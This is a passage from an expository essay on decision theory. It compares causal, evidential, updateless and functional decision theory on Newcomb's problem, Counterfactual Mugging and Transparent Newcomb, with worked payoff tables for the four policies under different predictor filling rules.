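# Transparent Newcomb and Agent Simulates Predictor: two tests of updateless decision-making

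## Newcomb's problem, policies and the updateless rule

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. In Newcomb's problem, one of the field's best-known thought experiments, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and sets up a reward based on that forecast before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969.

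Two later variants of Newcomb's problem change what the agent can know about the forecast. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what the predictor has done before choosing. In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), the agent can't see the forecast but has enough computing power to work out what it must be. In both cases the agent can learn something that makes its best advance plan look like a mistake, but an updateless agent carries out the plan anyway. The reasons for doing so are easier to see in the ordinary problem, where the agent learns nothing about the forecast before it chooses.

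### The ordinary problem

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in box B if and only if it forecast one-boxing. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has left and the contents of box B can no longer change. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts and treat dollars as utility, so twice the money is worth twice as much to the agent.

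| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out the usual reading of the 99% figure, which is that the predictor is right with the same probability R about people who one-box and people who two-box. A 99% success rate over everyone would be too weak a condition, because if 99 in every 100 people two-box, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing meets it without any skill and is wrong about every one-boxer.

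With R = 0.99 in Neal's sense, the expected payoffs given each choice are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

This is the expected-value argument for one-boxing. It only needs a predictor slightly better than a coin toss, because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000. In general, one-boxing has an expected value of R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

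The argument for two-boxing does not depend on R. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see what it holds but can't signal. If the friend sees a million, two-boxing gets $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets $1,000,000. If the friend sees nothing, two-boxing gets $1,000 and one-boxing gets $0. The friend would prefer that the agent take both boxes in either case. An act dominates the alternative if it does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect, and the dominance principle is to choose such an act.

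Each argument looks sound on its own, and opinion remains split. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

### Two ways of evaluating an act

The split in intuitions corresponds to two formal rules. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantities that the two rules maximise as follows, with U for utility, D for the decision, d for a particular act and o for whatever the agent has observed:

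EDT: E[U | D = d, o]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), o]

The only difference is the "do", a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality. An agent that conditions on an act treats it as evidence and updates its beliefs about everything correlated with it. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the agent's probability that box B is full to 0.99, so it one-boxes. An agent that applies "do" instead imagines the act being set from outside, which cuts the links from the act's causes to the act and changes only the act's effects. Since the act has no effect on box B, the probability that the box is full is the same number p for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is.

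(There is a technical wrinkle for EDT. An agent that is already certain it will two-box can't condition on one-boxing, because that event has probability zero. The standard verdict assumes that the agent gives both acts some probability.)

If Newcomb's problem were the only evidence, one might conclude that EDT is simply the more profitable rule. But there are cases where it does badly. In Yudkowsky's version of a well-worn example, 90% of people who chew a certain gum die of throat abscesses, against 10% of people who don't. The cause is a gene that produces both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die and 99% of abstainers; among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers. So gum helps everybody. Yet chewing it is bad news about one's genes, and an agent that follows EDT in its simple form abstains. (Some defenders of EDT deny this, on the ground that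 an agent which notices its own craving already has the bad news.)

Nozick asked one-boxers to name the difference between the two cases. In both, something already settled determines the large stake, and the agent then decides whether to take a small sure gain. Yudkowsky answers by asking what an agent would commit to in advance. A CDT agent that can commit before the predictor examines it will commit to one-boxing, because at that stage the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. The same agent has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since the commitment wouldn't change its genes. This seems to be a real difference, even by CDT's own standards, provided the agent can commit early enough.

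Causal decision theorists grant that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, just as one could reward people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can always rig a problem in favour of a bad rule. For example, a predictor could enrich only the agents that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it forecasts, and pays the same however the agent arrived at that act. Whether this settles the matter depends on whether an agent's payoff is the right measure of its rationality, which is what the two camps disagree about.

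### From acts to policies

Even if it is better to be the sort of agent that would have committed itself in advance, an agent can't foresee every problem that calls for a commitment. The updateless proposal is that an agent should always act as it would have committed to act, even if it never made the commitment.

Stating this precisely requires treating the agent as choosing a policy rather than a single act. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In ordinary Newcomb the agent makes no observation that bears on the choice, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected payoff, calculated before the agent learns anything about the prediction.

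The updateless rule then has two steps. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formal version. Let f range over the maps from observations to actions, let E range over the possible histories of the world, and let M(f, E) be the probability, by the agent's prior beliefs, that history E occurs if the agent implements f. Then:

Step 1: find the map f* that maximises EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all histories E.

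Step 2: on observing x, do f*(x).

The agent uses the observation x only in the second step, to look up what to do. It never uses x to revise the probabilities by which it ranked the maps.

Counterfactual Mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, shows how much this matters. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, a perfect predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $10,000 if so. A policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an ex ante value of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So f* is the policy of paying, and an updateless agent that sees heads pays the $100.

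An agent that updates on heads sees a choice between paying $0 and paying $100, so it refuses to pay. It would refuse even if it were choosing among policies, because it now gives tails a probability of zero, and the best policy is then one that refuses on heads. MacDermott and colleagues stress that choosing a policy makes no difference by itself, and that the agent must also stop conditioning on what it has observed.

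Older terms describe the gap between the $5,050 plan and the refusal. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent sure of following it could rationally settle on it in advance, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each choice point. Dynamic consistency is the principle that a plan is choosable exactly when it is implementable. The principle fails for an updating agent in Counterfactual Mugging, because paying is choosable but not implementable when heads comes up. An updateless agent satisfies the principle by evaluating every later step from the earlier standpoint. The obvious objection is that this makes consistency too easy, since the agent gives up $100 for the sake of an outcome that it knows did not happen.

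### How the rule developed

The idea of choosing the best policy to follow, rather than the best action to take, predates the name. MacDermott and colleagues trace it to David Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" (1994) and Christopher Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010).

Wei Dai reached nearly the same view by treating agents as computer programs. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he published his first post on the subject on the discussion forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, and did not yet use the term "updateless decision theory" (UDT). The post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. The agent asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y. Any program that calls S on X, or calls a logically equivalent subroutine, would receive Y.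 The agent views the world as a program containing such calls, and picks the Y that leads to the best run of that program. It does no separate Bayesian updating. It can ignore any part of the world that neither runs S on X nor depends logically on the result, because the choice of Y makes no difference there.

This first version, later labelled UDT1, picks an output only for the input it actually received. This causes a flaw, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a small game. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The organiser also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent's prior beliefs make it fairly sure that it would say "$10" on the other side, then "$10" is the best single output on this side, and the same reasoning applies on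 the other. The agent therefore collects $10 and misses the $20 it could have had by answering "$20" on both sides.

Dai published a fix in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The revised agent, UDT1.1, follows the two-step rule above. It first chooses the best input-output map without using the input it has received, then looks up that input in the map. In the coin game there are four maps. Saying "$10" on both sides earns $10, saying "$20" on both sides earns $20, and the two mixed maps earn nothing, so the agent says "$20".

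### Choices and predictions that depend on one function

The rule doesn't specify how to calculate M(f, E), the probability of each history if the agent implements f. To do so, the agent needs some way to tell how a prediction would vary with f. Dai assigned this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine but left open how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares try to say more about this connection in functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the mathematical function that its decision computes.

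Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who reads 7336 on one display can be nearly certain of what the other shows, because both calculators compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on that function. A faulty circuit in one calculator would weaken the connection but not remove it. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the first one's owner had bought a green one instead.

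A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator. The model and the agent compute the same decision function, the model on Monday and the agent on Tuesday. So when an FDT agent considers two-boxing, it supposes that the function returns "two-box" on both days, in which case the predictor probably left box B empty. The expected value is $11,000 for two-boxing and $990,000 for one-boxing, the same as under EDT. In the gum case, the gene does not model the agent's reasoning, so the agent holds its genetic risk fixed while it compares the options and decides to chew the gum.

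But the function has only one possible output. If it returns "one-box", then supposing that it returns "two-box" is as contradictory as supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory general theory of what would follow from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of such a theory as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and their formal rule takes a graph of the logical dependencies as given.

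FDT and UDT both hold that a decision fixes the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, but they differ in how the agent should reason about the consequences. In FDT the agent intervenes on a node in a graph, much as in CDT, except that the node stands for the function's output rather than a bodily movement. Dai's formulation of UDT is closer to EDT, because the agent conditions on what its algorithm returns. The 2017 FDT equation also selects one output for one observation, as UDT1 does, though a footnote says that the two authors prefer a version that ranges over policies. MacDermott and colleagues, who treat FDT as the policy version, caution that the two theories are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition. In most of the cases that follow, "updateless agent" can refer to an agent that follows either theory.

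Updatelessness is also distinct from the shared function, and an agent can have either without the other. MacDermott and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that run identical source code. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An updateless version of CDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the agent's policy causally influences the predictor that examines it, but it defects against its twin because neither agent's policy causes the other's. An agent that treats both policies as outputs of one function cooperates even if it updates on everything it sees. However, this updating agent takes both boxes once it sees their contents, so a shared function does not guarantee one-boxing in Transparent Newcomb.

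### Three senses of predictive power

A predictor can be more or less powerful in at least three ways, and conflating them leads to mistakes in arguments about Newcomb's problem.

In the ordinary statement of the problem, accuracy means the probability R that the forecast matches the choice, however the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose a predictor relies entirely on an inherited trait that correlates with one-boxing, and the agent doesn't know what the trait is or whether they have it. R could still be high, and an EDT agent would one-box. But the forecast would correlate with the choice without depending on the agent's decision, like the gene in the chewing gum problem, so an FDT agent would take both boxes.

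It also matters when the copy of the agent that the predictor examines was made. A CDT agent that can still influence the copy has a causal reason to become a one-boxer, but loses that reason once the copy exists. According to LessWrong, a CDT agent in Counterfactual Mugging will commit to paying if asked before the predictor scans it, but will refuse if asked after the scan, even while the coin is still in the air. An old copy may also differ from the present agent, in which case the two no longer compute quite the same function.

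The remaining sense is how much the predictor and the agent can compute about each other. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has more computing power. In ASP, the agent can run the predictor's whole calculation, while the predictor can reason about the agent only in general terms. The predictor is then logically uncertain, meaning that it is unsure what follows from facts it already has, such as the output of a program it lacks the computing power to run.

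A predictor's accuracy does not depend only on its computing power. A very weak computer can perfectly predict an agent whose entire program is an instruction to take box B, while a very powerful computer can fail because its copy of the agent is ten years old.

### What a test case is for

Many philosophers doubt that anyone could meet Newcomb's predictor. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory (EDT), who calls the situation science-fictional even at 90% accuracy, and José Luis Bermúdez, who challenges anyone who thinks the problem counts against EDT to describe in full one case that meets its conditions. Neal argues that a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns, without exotic technology, to become accurate enough for EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) to disagree, and that the sensible choice in such a setting is to take both boxes. But he thinks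 near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, that the right computation is enough for a mind) participants could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. In that case, he argues, even CDT favours one-boxing, because a simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

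The predictor's mechanism therefore matters as well as its accuracy, so a problem should specify both. Idealised cases can still be useful before anyone builds such a predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want a formal procedure that identifies the best available decision in any situation, and they consider extreme cases informative for that purpose. A test case holds everything fixed except one feature of a decision rule. Ordinary Newcomb isolates whether the agent treats its choice as bearing on a forecast that the choice cannot cause, while Counterfactual Mugging isolates whether it keeps giving weight to possibilities it has since ruled out. Such cases can reveal disagreements between decision rules that messier cases can hide.

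Soares and Fallenstein add that the extreme version of the problem often has a milder version. A program dealing with its own programmers already faces a Newcomb-type problem if they can predict its behaviour with 90% accuracy, since that is far above the 50.05% at which the two arguments about the boxes begin to conflict.

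## Transparent Newcomb with a predictor that never errs

Transparent Newcomb is the ordinary problem with a transparent box B, so the agent can see whether the million is there before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Writers usually credit the case to the computer scientist Gary Drescher, who tries in *Good and Real* (2006) to reconcile choice and ethics with a mechanical, perhaps deterministic, universe.

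The basic idea is older than the book. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, finds it in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978). In their variant, the subject takes whatever is in the opaque box, learns what it is, and then decides whether to take the thousand dollars. The events come in a different order, but the agent faces the same choice because it already knows what was in the opaque box. A less similar version appeared in Scientific American (1974), where the second box is transparent on its far side and someone has been staring into it for a week. The column concluded that this didn't seem significantly different from Newcomb's problem. But there, as with Yudkowsky's friend behind the box, the agent can't see in.

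(The word "transparent" can mislead in the older literature. Greene points out that John Broome, David Gauthier and Derek Parfit all use it of an agent whose choices other people can predict, whatever the boxes are made of.)

### Drescher's filling rule

Transparent Newcomb requires an exact account of what the predictor does, and Drescher gives one. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he describes the predictor in the ordinary problem as taking a very detailed snapshot of the agent's surroundings and simulating them faster than real time. He admits that this is physically implausible, but thinks it is logically possible as long as the simulator doesn't have to simulate itself. In the ordinary problem it doesn't have to, because the closed box hides the simulation's result from the agent, so the simulation can leave that result out.

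Glass walls remove this protection. What the agent sees is the result of the simulation, so a predictor that wanted to simulate the scene faithfully would need the answer before it started. Drescher's solution is to have the simulation presume, provisionally, that the agent sees a million dollars in box B. If the simulated agent then takes only box B, the predictor puts the million there for real. If the simulated agent takes both boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty. So the filling rule is:

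Fill box B if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing box B full.

What the agent would do on seeing an empty box plays no part in the rule.

### The four policies

The agent has four policies to choose from. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives them convenient names. The one-boxer and the two-boxer do the same thing whatever they see. The conformist does what the boxes suggest the predictor expected, one-boxing on full and two-boxing on empty. The rebel does the opposite. If the predictor never errs, Drescher's rule gives these results:

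| Policy | On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | What B holds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | one-box | two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | two-box | two-box | nothing | $1,000 |
| Rebel | two-box | one-box | nothing | $0 |

No policy earns $1,001,000, the largest payoff in ordinary Newcomb. To collect it, an agent would have to take both boxes when box B is full, and the predictor never fills box B for an agent that would do so. The rebel does worst, because it finds box B empty, takes only that box, and earns nothing.

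By the updateless rule, then, the agent should settle on a policy of one-boxing on full, and should keep to it with the million in plain view. The plan for an empty box makes no difference, since an agent that one-boxes on full never meets one. (That holds only while the predictor never errs.)

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* says that the case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, and that this is not in dispute between decision theories. In that story, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and gives him a lift only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town, so a traveller who would refuse to pay once there doesn't get the lift. When he decides whether to pay, the traveller can see that he is safe, just as the agent can see that box B is full.

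### What each theory recommends on a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the case from the position of an agent that has just seen a full box. A CDT agent calculates an expected value of $1,001,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so it takes both boxes. An EDT agent calculates the same values and also takes both. But the predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so neither agent ever sees a full box. Each takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

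The CDT verdict is unsurprising, since a CDT agent two-boxes even when the box is closed. Greene notes that the dominance argument still applies unchanged. The EDT verdict needs more explanation, because an EDT agent one-boxes when it can't see inside the box.

The reason is easiest to see by writing down how much better two-boxing looks to an EDT agent that has observed o:

$1,000 + $1,000,000 × [P(full | two-box, o) − P(full | one-box, o)]

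When box B is closed, the agent has observed nothing relevant. With a near-perfect predictor, the first probability is close to 0 and the second close to 1, so the bracket is about −1 and two-boxing looks about $999,000 worse. Once the agent has seen that the box is full, both probabilities are 1, whichever act it considers. The bracket is then 0, and two-boxing looks $1,000 better. EDT favored one-boxing only because the act is evidence about the box, and looking into the box makes that evidence redundant. According to Arbital, if such an agent learned of an act that didn't fit what it saw, it would conclude that the predictor had made its first mistake and would still believe what it saw.

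An EDT agent would pay to avoid seeing what the boxes hold. Suppose the predictor knows in advance whether the agent will look. An EDT agent that doesn't look gets $1,000,000 and one that looks gets $1,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for a blindfold. This holds even though it already knows that it would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw. Greene cites a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that rules out this pattern. Under this principle, an agent who can infer that a particular option would seem best under full information, however that information turned out, should choose that option now. Greene observes that because the choice has no causal effect on what the boxes hold, the principle requires a theory to recommend the same choice whether the box is open or closed. CDT meets this requirement by two-boxing in both cases, and FDT by one-boxing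 in both.

EDT's difficulty with acts of probability zero returns if the agent is certain that the predictor cannot err, since the agent then assigns probability zero to two-boxing in front of a full box. Taken literally, Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT ignores such acts, so one-boxing is the only candidate left, and the EDT agent takes one box and gets rich. This looks more like an accident of the formula than a vindication of EDT. Arbital avoids the problem by stipulating that, for all the agent knows, the predictor might be wrong next time. So the standard verdict on EDT concerns an agent that gives some probability to an error, however small, whether or not the predictor ever makes one.

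### The FDT calculation

An FDT agent, by contrast, models the situation with one variable for what its decision function returns on the input "full" and another for what the function returns on the input "empty". The prediction determines which of the two controls the agent's body. When the agent sees a full box, it learns which variable it is setting, but it doesn't hold the contents of the box fixed while it compares its options.

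Let r be the predictor's accuracy and q the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box. The expected values of the two outputs on "full" are:

One-box: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × q × $1,000

Two-box: (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × q × $1,000

With r = 1, these come to $1,000,000 for one-boxing and at most $1,000 for two-boxing, as in the table of policies. Yudkowsky and Soares use r = 0.99, which gives $990,000 + $10q for one-boxing and $10,010 + $990q for two-boxing. (Their paper prints the $10,010 as "$110,00", evidently a typo.) One-boxing yields far more at either value of r, so the FDT agent takes only box B, and the predictor, having followed the same reasoning, has filled it.

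When the agent considers two-boxing, it imagines a situation in which it would almost certainly be looking at an empty box, even though the box in front of it is full. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent regards its present thoughts as the procedure it runs on seeing a full box. The predictor has certainly modelled that procedure, but the agent's body will carry it out only if the box is full. If the procedure returned "two-box", the body would probably be running the empty-box procedure instead.

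The FDT agent one-boxes only if its calculation doesn't hold the observation fixed. The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this step still includes the condition that the agent observes a full box, but their calculation also gives weight to the empty box. If the observation were held fixed, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so the agent would two-box.

The same point helps explain an apparent disagreement about agents that reason about a shared function but do update. MacDermott and colleagues' version of such an agent two-boxes here. According to Arbital, timeless decision theory (Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT) one-boxes even without being updateless, because the agent concludes from its model that box B would have been empty had its algorithm returned "take both". These seem to be two ways of formalising "updating". An agent can learn that the box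 is full but let its contents vary when it supposes a different output of its algorithm, which allows it to one-box, or it can hold the box full in every supposition, which forces it to two-box.

### Other filling rules

Whether an updateless agent one-boxes when it sees a full box depends on what the predictor is predicting.

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent seeing an *empty* box, and fills box B if and only if the agent would one-box then. The one-boxer and the two-boxer get the same amounts as before. The conformist would two-box on an empty box, so the predictor leaves box B empty and the conformist gets $1,000. The rebel did worst of the four under Drescher's rule but does best here. It would one-box on an empty box, so the predictor fills box B, and the rebel sees the million, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

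A third possibility is that the predictor forecasts what the participant will actually do, without assuming any particular observation. In Schwarz's version, roughly, a demon puts a million in the right-hand box if she has predicted that the participant one-boxes, and nothing if she has predicted that the participant two-boxes. This is probably the most natural way to adapt Newcomb's original wording to a glass box, but it determines the outcome for only two of the four policies.

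| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box | Forecast must match what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 | no correct forecast exists |

The conformist one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty, so either prediction comes true, and the rule doesn't determine which one the predictor makes. The rebel two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty, so either prediction turns out false. Arbital gives this as the reason no predictor could follow the unconditional rule for every possible agent.

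A predictor that considers both observations therefore needs a default. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* looks at a predictor that simulates the agent twice, once with each configuration of the boxes. It fills box B if the agent one-boxes both times, leaves it empty if the agent two-boxes both times, and otherwise uses the default. The post doesn't specify the default, but the best policy depends on it. If the default is a full box, the rebel gets $1,001,000 and has the best policy. If the default is an empty box, the rebel gets $0, the conformist gets $1,000, and only the agent that one-boxes in both cases gets $1,000,000. In a variant that runs the second simulation only if the first forecast doesn't match the simulated configuration, the conformist's payoff depends on which configuration the predictor tries first.

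The one-boxer's payoff is the same under each rule, and so is the two-boxer's, which may be why authors often don't specify the rule. The rule doesn't matter if the choice is only between those two policies. But an updateless agent chooses among all four policies, and which one is best depends on the rule. One-boxing on a visible million is therefore the right answer under Drescher's rule, but "Transparent Newcomb" has no right answer if the rule isn't specified.

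### Observations that never happen

Under Drescher's rule, the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent would two-box on seeing it full. But if the predictor cannot err, such an agent can never see a full box, so one might doubt that there is any fact about what it would do on seeing one.

The simplest reply treats the agent as a procedure. A program that maps observations to acts has a definite output for the input "box B is full", just as a calculator has a definite answer to a sum that nobody will ever type in. The predictor can find that output by running a copy of the program on the input. For a two-boxer the input is false, but only the copy receives it. On this reading, "what the agent would do on seeing a full box" describes the program and doesn't require a possible world in which an infallible predictor gets a two-boxer wrong.

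The updateless rule avoids the trouble EDT had with an event of probability zero, because the agent never has to suppose that the event has happened and work out what follows. When an updateless agent evaluates the two-boxer's policy, every history with a full box has probability zero, so the $1,001,000 adds nothing to the policy's value.

Under this reading of the rule, the predictor's forecast can be checked only when it fills the box, by watching whether the agent one-boxes. When it leaves the box empty, it has predicted what the agent would have done with a full box, and the agent's actual behaviour can't refute that prediction. Arbital remarks that some people who found an empty box were indignant, and that, given the predictor's record in the cases that can be tested, they were probably wrong about what they would have done.

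Arbital also credits Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with a scheme for making money from this. Suppose the agent has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index closes higher. If box B is full in the morning, the predictor has in effect forecast a rise, and the agent can buy call options, which pay off if shares go up. An empty box is harder to exploit because it reveals what the agent would have done had the box been full. It indicates a fall only if the market would have moved the same way in either case, whatever options the agent bought.

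The reading in terms of programs leaves open what an agent should think when it sees the million. If the agent is inclined to two-box and is sure that the predictor never errs, it has to explain why the box is full. One possibility is that the agent is the copy. According to *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, this thought might lead even CDT and EDT agents to one-box, much as in Neal's argument about the ordinary problem. Suppose a CDT agent gives probability s to being the copy, cares only about the real agent's money, and expects the real agent to one-box if it finds a full box. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so it is better whenever s exceeds 0.1%. With two simulations and one real choice, the post puts the probability of being in a simulation at two thirds.

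This may well be right about a predictor that runs lifelike simulations. It doesn't apply to a predictor that studies the agent's source code and proves a theorem about it, because that predictor creates no copy that the agent might be. An updateless agent one-boxes against both kinds of predictor.

Another approach is to have the agent set aside what it has seen and choose as though the box were closed. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* calls this the Erasure Approach. It reports a long-held doubt about the required forgetting and a later conclusion that the approach frames the case poorly. The doubt is reasonable because an agent that forgets whether the box is full must either always one-box or always two-box. It therefore can't carry out the rebel's policy, which is worth $1,001,000 when the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing an empty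 box. An updateless agent can follow that policy because its choice can still depend on what it sees.

### Acting for the sake of what already obtains

Drescher argues for leaving the $1,000 behind without mentioning policies. He starts from choice in a deterministic world. His talk describes a simulated creature that can step one way and get some fruit or step the other way and fall off a cliff. The program determines in advance that the creature will go for the fruit, but the creature does so *because* it worked out what would happen if it went the other way. In such a world the rejected option is always impossible, and considering it is part of how the creature rejects it. So the fact that nobody two-boxes in front of a full box doesn't by itself prevent us from asking what would be the case if someone did.

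Drescher next argues that an agent can have a choice about things it doesn't cause. He defines a predicate P that is true of the total state of the universe at a given moment if and only if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later. Suppose he would like P to have been true a billion years ago. He only has to raise his right hand. Doing so neither changes the past nor causes anything in it. But, given determinism, he has exactly as much choice about the past truth of P as about raising his hand. Refusing to raise it because the past is fixed would be a fatalist's mistake, and would mean giving up a goal he could have achieved.

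A Newcomb predictor makes this curiosity affect how much money the agent gets, because it reads the past state and pays according to what that state implies about the choice. In the transparent case, the agent sees that box B is full and takes only that box, because if it took both, the earlier state would have been different and box B would be empty. Drescher holds that box B would then not contain the money, "even though in fact it does, and even though that can't change".

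Clark's 2006 review of *Good and Real* calls this link between an act and a desired state a subjunctive means-end relation, and concludes that it can be rational to act for the sake of something one knows is already the case. Clark adds that this was not intuitive to him after a first pass through the argument. Drescher calls the advice "more shockingly counter-intuitive" than he can hope to establish in a short talk, but he still applies it to ethics. He argues that a person in a prisoner's dilemma may have reason to cooperate even after learning that the other player has cooperated, and that this is the same reason the agent has for leaving the $1,000 in the glass box.

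The hard step, I think many readers will find, is smaller than it looks in Drescher's presentation.

Supposing that the agent sees a full box and takes both boxes means giving up either the belief that the box is full or the belief that the predictor never errs. CDT and EDT agents suppose that the predictor erred, while Drescher supposes that the box is empty. Determinism makes his supposition defensible, but it doesn't show that it is the right one for making choices. A two-boxer can accept everything about the raised hand and still prefer to keep believing that the box is full, because they can see that it is.

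A 2009 review of *Good and Real* on the Bayesian Investor blog raises a related objection. The reviewer agrees that one should one-box, but doesn't understand what the subjunctive relation is. Drescher places it somewhere between causation and correlation. It behaves much like causation, but the reviewer sees no reason to treat it as more than a correlation unless it is causation.

If it is only correlation, Drescher needs a way to avoid the bad advice about chewing gum. He has part of an answer, because the link in the hand-raising example is stricter than an ordinary correlation. Given the laws of physics, the raised hand *entails* that P was true, whereas plenty of people without the gene chew gum. But if all chewers, and only chewers, had the gene, chewing would entail having it just as strictly. Entailment alone therefore doesn't distinguish such a gene from a perfect predictor, and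 it is not obvious that one should abstain in order to have had better genes.

The reviewer prefers to call the relation causal, so that one-boxing causes the predictor to put the money in the box. This requires assuming that the agent makes its choice at one time and only later notices that the choice has become irrevocable. That assumption avoids causes that come after their effects, but it is awkward when the box is transparent, because an agent that sees the million and is still weighing the extra $1,000 would have to regard its deliberation as finding out what it had already chosen. Drescher rejects this view because he thinks causal relations specify how the universe gets from earlier states to later ones.

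The shared function in FDT is a narrower relation than either, and it distinguishes a predictor from even a perfect gene. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who list Drescher among their forerunners, still lack a general theory of the suppositions FDT requires. Drescher acknowledges a similar gap. He calls the theory in his book a sketch of "a modified evidentialist theory" and grants that a fully convincing case would need an account of the "would be" relation that he has not supplied.

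## Transparent Newcomb with a predictor that sometimes errs

With a predictor that never errs, some parts of an agent's policy are never used. If the predictor errs even occasionally, any agent may find box B full or empty, so every part of its policy affects how much it can expect to earn.

### The value of each policy

Suppose the predictor still follows Drescher's rule of filling box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing the box full. Let q be the probability that this forecast is right. (The FDT calculation in the previous section used r for the accuracy and q for something else.) As in Neal's version of the ordinary problem, q is the same for agents that would one-box and agents that would two-box.

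An agent that would one-box on full finds a full box with probability q and an empty one with probability 1 − q. For an agent that would two-box on full, the two probabilities swap. The ex ante values are:

One-boxer: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q

Conformist (one-box on full, two-box on empty): q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000 + $999,000q

Two-boxer: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q

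Rebel (two-box on full, one-box on empty): q × $0 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,001,000q

| Accuracy q | One-boxer | Conformist | Two-boxer | Rebel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,500 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $900,100 | $101,000 | $100,100 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 | $10,010 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

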